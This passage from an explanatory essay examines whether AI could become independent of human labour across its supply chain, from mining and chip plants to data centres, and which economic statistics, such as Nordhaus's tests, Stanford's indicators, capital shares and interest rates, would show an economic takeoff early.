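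Better robots would do little to open new mines sooner. Crux Investor, citing S&P Global, reports that a mine takes an average of 16.3 years to open: 12.3 for discovery, exploration and studies, 1.7 between the studies and the start of construction, and 2.3 for construction. Robots that built twice as fast would save just over a year. For copper mines, S&P Global (2026) gives an average of 17.5 years. Manalo, who analyses mines for S&P Global, finds that projects that have not yet opened will take nearly 30 years on average, largely because of permits.

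These delays matter more for power lines and data-centre wiring than for chips, which contain very little metal. Existing mines can also expand much sooner than new ones can open. Still, the delays are a problem for one of Cotra's arguments. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold up automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. If a supplier was slow to automate, she says, AI companies could do its work themselves. That is plausible for chip design, but an AI company that bought a copper deposit would need the same permits as a mining company.

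### Chip plants: automated transport, human repairs

Chips begin as wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon. Furnaces melt the silicon and slowly pull out a single large crystal, then saws slice it into wafers. Software controls the temperature and pulling speed for days at a time. People load, clean and repair the furnaces, and work out why a crystal grew badly.

Transport inside a modern chip plant is almost completely automated. Vehicles on ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of up to 25 wafers between machines, and software assigns each box its next destination. The boxes are heavy, and people shed dust that can ruin a chip, so manufacturers had good reasons to automate this job decades ago. The job is also unusually easy to automate, because every box has the same shape and every machine has a standard loading port.

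The machines themselves need much more attention. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD finding that making a chip can take more than 1,000 process steps and as many as 500 chemicals. If each of 1,000 steps went right 99.9% of the time, only 37% of chips would get through all of them without a fault. Raising the success rate of each step to 99.99% would increase that share to 90%. Plants therefore depend on engineers who constantly adjust the machines and find the causes of tiny faults.

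Adding robots can increase demand for skilled staff. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) reports that a manager at a new Texas Instruments plant in Utah asked a nearby technical university for 800 trained technicians within a year to program its robots. The dean said this was impossible. The story is second-hand, but it is consistent with laboratory robotics, where engineers must prepare each new task for a robot.

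In their exchange, Cotra and Lee disagreed about how much would be gained by automating the remaining work. Lee suspected that machines already do most routine tasks, and asked whether a plant would run dramatically faster without people. If automation only saved their salaries, he didn't expect a huge profit. TSMC's accounts support him on the salary savings. If each of its 84,000 employees cost $100,000 a year, the total would be about $8 billion, or 9% of its 2024 revenue.

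Cotra replied that the larger gain would come from building more plants. She expects demand for AI chips to outgrow what TSMC can make. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years, and Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could have paid for the last three years of that investment. With that much money available, a shortage of people who know how to run a plant could limit expansion more than cost does.

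Lee thinks tacit knowledge may be the scarce resource. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) similarly describes the expertise needed to produce enough working chips as hard to replicate. TSMC's experience in Arizona shows how such knowledge spreads. In 2023, the company blamed a delay there on a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and it sent experienced staff from Taiwan. By early 2025, it reported that the share of working chips was about as high in Arizona as in Taiwan.

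So the knowledge moved in a few years, but only because people who had it went there and taught others. This supports Cotra's case if AI learns from those experts while they are still working, but it doesn't answer Lee's harder question of what would happen if they were suddenly gone.

### The machines that make chips

Building the machines that make chips is harder to automate than making the chips, because so few machines are built. ASML, the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns, sold 44 of them in 2024, each with more than 100,000 parts. Technicians assemble and test each machine, take it apart for shipping, and reassemble it at the customer's plant. A specialised robot that fitted one part 44 times a year would not earn back its cost.

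Clara Collier, who moderated the exchange, pointed out to Cotra that chip plants have plenty of reason to train AI on their own processes, but many of their suppliers have much less. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle the suppliers' work, just as a single language model learned coding, conversation and essay writing. That makes sense for this kind of work, but automating the last parts of the supply chain then depends on the kind of robot that is furthest from being ready.

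### Power stations and data centres

A gas-fired power station that could supply a very large data centre needs only a few dozen permanent staff, because software controls the turbines. A nuclear station of the same size needs 500 to 800. Both need extra crews during maintenance shutdowns, and these crews do much of their work in cramped spaces designed for people. Solar farms need the fewest staff, and robots are starting to help build them. The American power company AES has used a robot called Maximo to lift panels into place alongside a human crew.

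Construction is far less automated than operation. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2023) that output per US construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Every site is different, and workers have to run cables and pipes through spaces that change from day to day. Smith estimates in *Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?* that the country will need 140,000 electricians, pipefitters, welders, equipment operators and labourers by 2030 to build AI infrastructure. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 63% of data-centre executives named a shortage of skilled labour as their main obstacle to finding staff, which suggests that robots are not about to replace these workers.

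Once a data centre is open, software can deal with many faults but cannot repair the hardware. Meta reported in 2024 that training one of its models on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, with about 78% of the interruptions caused by confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software restarted the work almost every time, and only three interruptions needed significant intervention by staff, but people still had to replace the broken parts. At the same rate, a site with half a million chips would have about 185 hardware faults a day. If each took a technician an hour to repair, the work would fill about 23 eight-hour shifts a day. Such a large site would need very few technicians for these repairs, but without them the number of working chips would steadily fall.

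### How many people does AI need?

Cotra wants someone to track how many people work to supply AI with chips, power and data centres, and she guesses tens of millions. That is much higher than the employment figures for individual companies would suggest, because it includes suppliers, their suppliers and so on. Collier objected that it is hard to separate the chips and power that support AI from the rest of the economy.

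Spending on a finished product becomes income for everyone who helped make it, at every stage, so it can be used to estimate roughly how many people the work requires. The US economy employs about 5 people for each $1 million of output, and the world as a whole about 30. If AI infrastructure costs $400 billion a year, supplying it would take about 2 million people at the US ratio and 12 million at the world ratio. Much of that spending pays for expansion, so maintaining what already exists would take fewer people.

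Cotra's guess could still be right, because these figures count only AI's share of the work. A chip plant also makes chips for phones and cars, and it could not run with a tenth of its staff if AI were its only customer. The same is true of ports, roads and the factories that supply 500 chemicals. Counting everyone whose absence would stop the work, instead of only AI's share of the workers, could change the answer by a factor of ten. To track change, a count would need to use the same definition every year.

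Cotra also expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and people still do odd jobs throughout the chain. Nobody would know for certain how easily machines could replace those last workers.

### Demand or automation?

Money and electricity going into data centres are easy to mistake for signs that AI is close to running its own supply chain. They show that customers, or at least investors, want more AI. The figures are certainly large:

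- Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft invested more than $400 billion in 2025, largely in data centres, compared with roughly $240 billion in 2024.
- Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expected their consumption to more than double by 2030.
- The data centres OpenAI uses grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. That is a doubling about every seven months.

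All of this could happen without a single new robot, if companies simply hired more people. The sign of automation is a fall in the amount of human labour needed for each unit of capacity. TSMC's annual reports allow a rough calculation for chip plants:

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 51,000 | 84,000 |
| Yearly capacity, in standard 12-inch wafers | 12 million | 17 million |
| Employees per 1,000 wafers | 4.3 | 4.9 |

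By this measure, TSMC needed slightly more people per wafer in 2024 than in 2019, so there is no sign here that people were disappearing from chip-making. Automation may still have advanced more than the figures suggest, because newer chips take more steps to make and the company was also hiring for research and for plants abroad.

The number of employees per unit of computing power would have fallen to about a seventh of its earlier level, even though the number per wafer rose, because chips improved. Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2019 and the one it was selling in large numbers by early 2024 were almost exactly the same size, but the newer chip could do about eight times as many calculations a second. Better chips reduce the number of people needed for a given amount of AI, which is what Cotra wants to track. But they can't reduce it to zero, so labour per wafer is the better sign of automation.

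For most other links, the available figures are too broad to separate out the work that supports AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes output per hour for whole industries, such as metal mining and electronic components, and its construction figures have no category for data centres. No official series tracks the hours of work that go into each megawatt. Demand is much easier to follow. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, a commercial database, tracks more than 5,000 data centres through permits, power use and satellite images.

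Builders could report how much labour each megawatt takes. If 6,000 people took two years to build the 1.2 gigawatts planned at Abilene, each megawatt would take 10 person-years. Adding 10 gigawatts a year at that rate would occupy 100,000 people, which is in line with Smith's estimate. If later sites took only 5 person-years per megawatt, robots might be doing more of the work, or builders might be ordering ready-made sections that people had wired in factories. The count would therefore have to include suppliers' hours.

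## Would economic statistics show a takeoff, and how early?

Governments don't track how much human work AI's supply chain needs, but they regularly publish figures on growth, profits, investment, electricity and interest rates. A takeoff would eventually change all of them. A figure would give useful warning only if it changed well before the whole economy did, and in a way that an ordinary boom would not cause.

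### Nordhaus's six tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defined a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing would make growth rise rapidly. His theory depends on how easily firms can replace workers with *information capital*, such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution σ between the two is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on information capital as it gets cheaper, and growth depends less and less on the number of workers.

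Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation with σ at 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that becomes 10% more effective every year. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, but the acceleration takes a long time. In an economy with only capital and labour as inputs, a hundredfold increase in effective capital per worker would multiply the ratio of capital income to labour income by 100^0.2, or about 2.5. If capital began with a third of all income, it would end up with 56%.

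Nordhaus proposed six tests. The last column of the table shows which of them the Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept in *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators. The set went online in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker and is now called the Transformation Tracker.

| Test | Why it should accompany a singularity | Stanford's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | A shortage of workers no longer limits output | Dropped: timely, consistent estimates of σ are hard to maintain |
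| Productivity growth is rising | Better machines raise output throughout the economy | Kept |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Machines do more of the work | Kept |
| Capital is growing faster than output | Firms accumulate machines | Dropped: the ratio could move either way |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Firms invest most heavily in computing | Kept |
| More productivity growth is missing from official accounts | Many digital benefits have no price | Dropped for now: no regular estimates exist |

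The ratio of capital to output could rise early in a takeoff, if firms install many machines before those machines produce much. It could fall later, once robots run factories day and night and get more output from the same equipment.

According to Overcoming Bias, the data contradicted four of Nordhaus's six predictions. Productivity growth, for instance, was slowing rather than accelerating. The shares of capital and information capital were rising, but so slowly that a singularity would be a century or more away. Nordhaus concluded that it was "not near", which the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* interprets as not before 2100.

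Tom Davidson considered a similar objection in an earlier report, which *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* summarises. The objection is that AI should transform some industries before it transforms the whole economy, so if no industry is growing extraordinarily fast yet, explosive growth can't be close. Davidson found this plausible and cited Nordhaus's figures, but thought it counted mainly against explosive growth before 2050.

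Both arguments depend on a gradual approach to takeoff. Trammell and Korinek describe a simple economy in which the change is sudden. Robots that can do everything a worker does are possible from the start, but too expensive to build. Growth and labour's share of income stay constant until rising wages make the robots worthwhile. Then growth accelerates and labour's share begins to fall. If capital earns a third of income, this happens once a robot costs less than twice as much as the equipment an average worker uses. Before that point, Nordhaus's tests on productivity growth and the capital share would show nothing unusual. Real robots would become worthwhile in some jobs years before others, so the change would be less sudden, but a flat trend is still weak evidence that no takeoff is coming.

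### How Stanford grades the evidence

The tracker has 12 indicators. Besides the tests it keeps from Nordhaus, it covers output growth, output per hour of work, long-term interest rates, energy use, electricity generation and a measure of capital's share along whole supply chains. It grades each one in three steps:

1. Fit a straight-line trend to the series, usually from 1997 to 2019, and estimate how far the series tends to stray from the trend and for how long.
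2. Simulate many possible paths after 2019, supposing that the series had returned to its 2010 trend level and stayed there, apart from ordinary fluctuations.
3. Compare the average of the latest year's data with the simulated values. A result between the 80th and 95th percentiles is mild evidence of a transformation, and one at the 95th or above is strong evidence. A result at the 20th percentile or below is contradictory, and anything else is neutral.

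For shares, the calculation uses the logarithm of the odds, because a share cannot exceed 100%. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as one from 90% to about 93%.

In the June 2026 version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's indicators, seven were neutral, three were mild and two were strong. On 1 July the lab raised the ten-year real interest rate (the rate after inflation) from neutral to mild, which left six neutral, four mild and two strong. The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation in either version.

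By chance, about 2.4 of 12 unrelated indicators would be at or above the 80th percentile. Six is well above that, but the indicators overlap, and the method counts old trends as evidence. Suppose a share has risen by half a percentage point a year since 2000 and rarely strays more than two points from its trend. By 2026 it would be eight points above its 2010 level and would count as strong evidence, even though it had risen at the same pace for 26 years.

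The two strong indicators are capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of business assets. Both continue upward trends that began before current AI. The lab deliberately counts persistent trends, which makes sense for measuring how far the economy has moved towards relying on capital, but does not help determine whether AI is speeding up that movement.

The mild indicators are also hard to interpret. Computers and related equipment have only regained the share of business equipment that they had in the early 2000s, and no takeoff followed then. Software's share of the combined value of software and research is rising too, but official statistics value software at what it would cost to replace today. If AI cut the cost of writing programs by nine-tenths and firms wrote five times as many, the measured value of their software would halve. Electricity generation is growing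 slightly faster than its historical average, which fits the boom in data centres but doesn't show that machines are replacing workers.

Growth in output and in both measures of productivity remains neutral. A clear rise in productivity growth would be better evidence of a takeoff than any of the current mild or strong readings, because productivity growth has had no long upward trend.

### Capital's share of the whole supply chain

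Machines could begin to reproduce themselves without much change in capital's share of national income. Trammell and Korinek give an extreme example in which machines make more machines without human labour, but people are still needed to make consumer goods. Labour's share of income from consumer goods could then stay constant while consumption grew rapidly. If capital received a third of that income and the stock of machines used to make consumer goods grew at 60% a year, consumption would grow at 20%. The example is unlikely to hold precisely because it depends on σ being exactly 1 in consumer industries. It still shows why the industries that make machines need separate attention.

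The *network-adjusted private capital share* measures how much of a dollar spent on a good ends up paying for capital instead of labour, counting every supplier. Suppose that the maker of a good pays 20 cents of each dollar to the owners of its equipment, 30 cents to its workers and 50 cents to a supplier. The supplier buys nothing from anyone else, and splits its income 60/40 between capital and labour. The share is then

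20 + 0.6 × 50 = 50 cents in the dollar, or 50%.

Counting the maker alone would give a capital share of 40%, because 20 of the 50 cents it doesn't pass on to suppliers go to capital. Real suppliers have suppliers of their own, so economists use input-output tables to calculate the shares for all industries at once, as Binder did for growth rates.

If the share for a good reached 100%, none of the money spent on it would pay for human work at any stage. The Stanford lab treats this as a complete loop in which machines reproduce themselves, but that is true only if the good is a machine that the loop needs. A solar farm with hardly any staff could have a share near 100% even if people had built all its panels, because input-output tables count the panels as equipment bought earlier rather than inputs used up in making this year's electricity. For the loop to be complete, the industries that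 make panels, robots and machine tools would have to reach 100% too.

Stanford tracks the share for electronics manufacturing, which is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry, which is below its peak earlier this century. This is consistent with TSMC's accounts, which show employees per wafer rising slightly between 2019 and 2024. But the US tables cover US factories, and most AI chips come from Taiwan, so automation in Taiwanese factories would hardly affect the US figure.

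Capital's share can rise without more automation. If a shortage raised the price of a chip containing 50 cents of labour from $1 to $2, capital's share would rise from 50% to 75% with the same people doing the same work. The number of hours worked per chip would help distinguish automation from a shortage.

Despite these problems, the measure is close to what matters for self-sufficient AI. *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that the key question is whether AI will become independent of labour. It names two conditions for much faster growth: the services that AI performs must make up a large majority of the economy, and supplying them must take very little human work. Capital's share of national income reflects both conditions, whereas the network-adjusted share for AI's suppliers would measure the second directly.

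### Interest rates as a forecast

Long-term interest rates could move years before output does, because they depend on what investors expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real interest rates whether people expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in ten years, or to be dead by then, have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

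In the simplest version of the theory,

real interest rate = ρ + η × (expected growth in consumption) + p,

where *p* is the yearly chance of an outcome that would make money worthless. As in Binder's formula for saving, ρ is impatience and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With η at 2, each extra point of expected growth adds two points to the interest rate, and a 1% yearly risk of extinction adds one.

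Uncertainty considerably weakens the signal from interest rates. If growth stayed at 2% for seven years and then ran at the 19% of a slow takeoff for three, people would end up about 1.6 times as rich as if growth had stayed at 2%, and an extra dollar would be worth only 40% as much to them. If investors were certain of this, the ten-year real rate would be about 9 percentage points higher. At even odds it would be 3.6 points higher, and at a 10% chance only 0.6 points. Interest rates could therefore show that investors were convinced of a takeoff, but they would hardly differ between a 10% chance and none.

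In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates now give less reason to think it is far off. Poleg's *5- and 10-year real interest rates* shows that by August 2026 these rates were well above the near-zero levels of the 2010s, though he warns that they include compensation for risk and are not direct forecasts of growth.

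AI does not seem to be the main reason that expected long-run real interest rates have risen, at least judging by the days around major AI releases. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the real rate that investors expect in five to ten years, once temporary disturbances have passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Its changes in the three days around each major AI release added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and US central bank meetings explained none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

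*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) similarly found that bond yields fell around the dates of 30 AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities. Yields were still lower six weeks later. They fell mostly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simplest theory, this means that investors responded to good news about AI by expecting slower consumption growth, or by thinking an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited plenty less likely.

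Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including that AI's gains might go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot, or that AI might make government debt safer by improving public finances. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, while shareholders earn far more than bondholders. But in an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca found that rates would rise substantially before transformative AI if each household's control over it depended on its wealth when the AI arrived.

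Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect of expected growth on interest rates depends on what kind of growth it is. Having three times as many shirts makes another shirt less valuable, but a new drug that adds ten healthy years could be worth saving every dollar to buy. People who expected growth of the second kind might save more, which would lower interest rates.

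The studies of AI releases are limited too, because they measure reactions to news and would miss pressure on interest rates that builds up slowly. Companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up even on days without AI news, as do shareholders who feel richer. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 share index rose 80% between ChatGPT's launch and late July 2026. It finds no sign that households are saving more out of fear, since the US saving rate is close to a historic low.

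So an approaching takeoff could raise or lower interest rates, and low rates would be weak evidence against one. A rise of several percentage points that government borrowing and inflation could not explain would be much more informative, because few other causes could produce it. No unexplained rise of that size has happened.

### Which figures would move first?

The table lists the main series in the order a gradual takeoff would probably affect them. The order is a judgement, and the publication times are approximate and for the United States.

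| Series | What would move it | When the figures appear |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term real interest rates | Investors expecting rapid growth | The same day |
| Computing's share of business capital | Firms buying computers before they automate much else | Once a year, about nine months after the year ends |
| Electricity generation | New data centres and factories starting up | About two months after the month ends |
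| Network-adjusted capital share of machine-making industries | Machines replacing people in factories and at their suppliers | Once a year, about nine months after the year ends |
| Output and output per hour | Automated production becoming large relative to everything else | One to two months after the quarter ends |
| Capital's share of national income | Machines replacing workers across the economy | Two to three months after the quarter ends |

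Because of publication delays, a series that responds later to a takeoff can still give an earlier warning. Electricity figures would probably show a build-out before the business capital accounts did, even though firms buy computers before they plug them in. Delays affect the network-adjusted share most. The yearly tables behind it combine many industries, and the most detailed tables, such as those for 2017 that Binder used, took about six years to appear. If the economy doubled every four years, a six-year-old table would describe an economy about a third of the current size.

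Binder expects early demand for factory workers. If that demand raised wages by more than profits, capital's share of income might even fall at first.

Data on particular groups of workers can show office automation before national totals do. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* shows that employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen noticeably since ChatGPT's release in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, and has grown in the other three. But that age group makes up only 7% of employment in the sample, and older workers don't show the same pattern. Surveys of how many people use AI at work are less helpful, since recent ones conflict on whether the number is rising or falling.

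GDP could still give several years' warning of a gradual economic takeoff, even if it is a late sign of automated research. Suppose that growth normally averages 2% and falls within 1.7 points of that in two years out of three. Under the tracker's rules, growth of about 3.4% would be mild evidence and 4.8% would be strong evidence. On a path like the invented example used to explain Christiano's test, where growth goes from 3% to 5%, 8%, 12% and upwards, it would pass 4.8% in the second year, five years before the end of the first four-year doubling of output. If growth instead stayed at 3% for three years and then jumped to 10%, 30% and 100%, the warning would come only two years before output had doubled in a single year.

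Averaging over a year adds to the delay. If growth jumped from 2% to 6% and stayed there, the yearly average would reach 4% after two quarters and 5% after three. Allowing a month for publication, the tracker would show strong evidence about ten months after the jump. Averaging over a shorter period would be quicker but would produce more false alarms. US output grew by about 6% in 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic.

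The most recent figures are the least reliable because they are still subject to revision. The first official estimate of a quarter's growth typically changes by about a percentage point, at an annual rate, as fuller data arrive. Productivity figures can be worse. *Neutral rates*, a data page that extends work by Ferreira and Shousha (2023), says its original sources for productivity growth are published only once a year, many months late, and are often revised substantially. Its trend estimates are also most sensitive to the last few observations, which matter most for an early warning. The page's recent history of interest rates therefore changes with every update.

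Geography may cause a longer delay than any of these. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff uses world output, while the Stanford tracker relies on US accounts and US government bonds. If robot factories multiplied first in China, which already leads in making and installing robots, the growth would appear in Chinese figures for electricity, machinery and metals, but the American series might at first show little more than cheaper imports.
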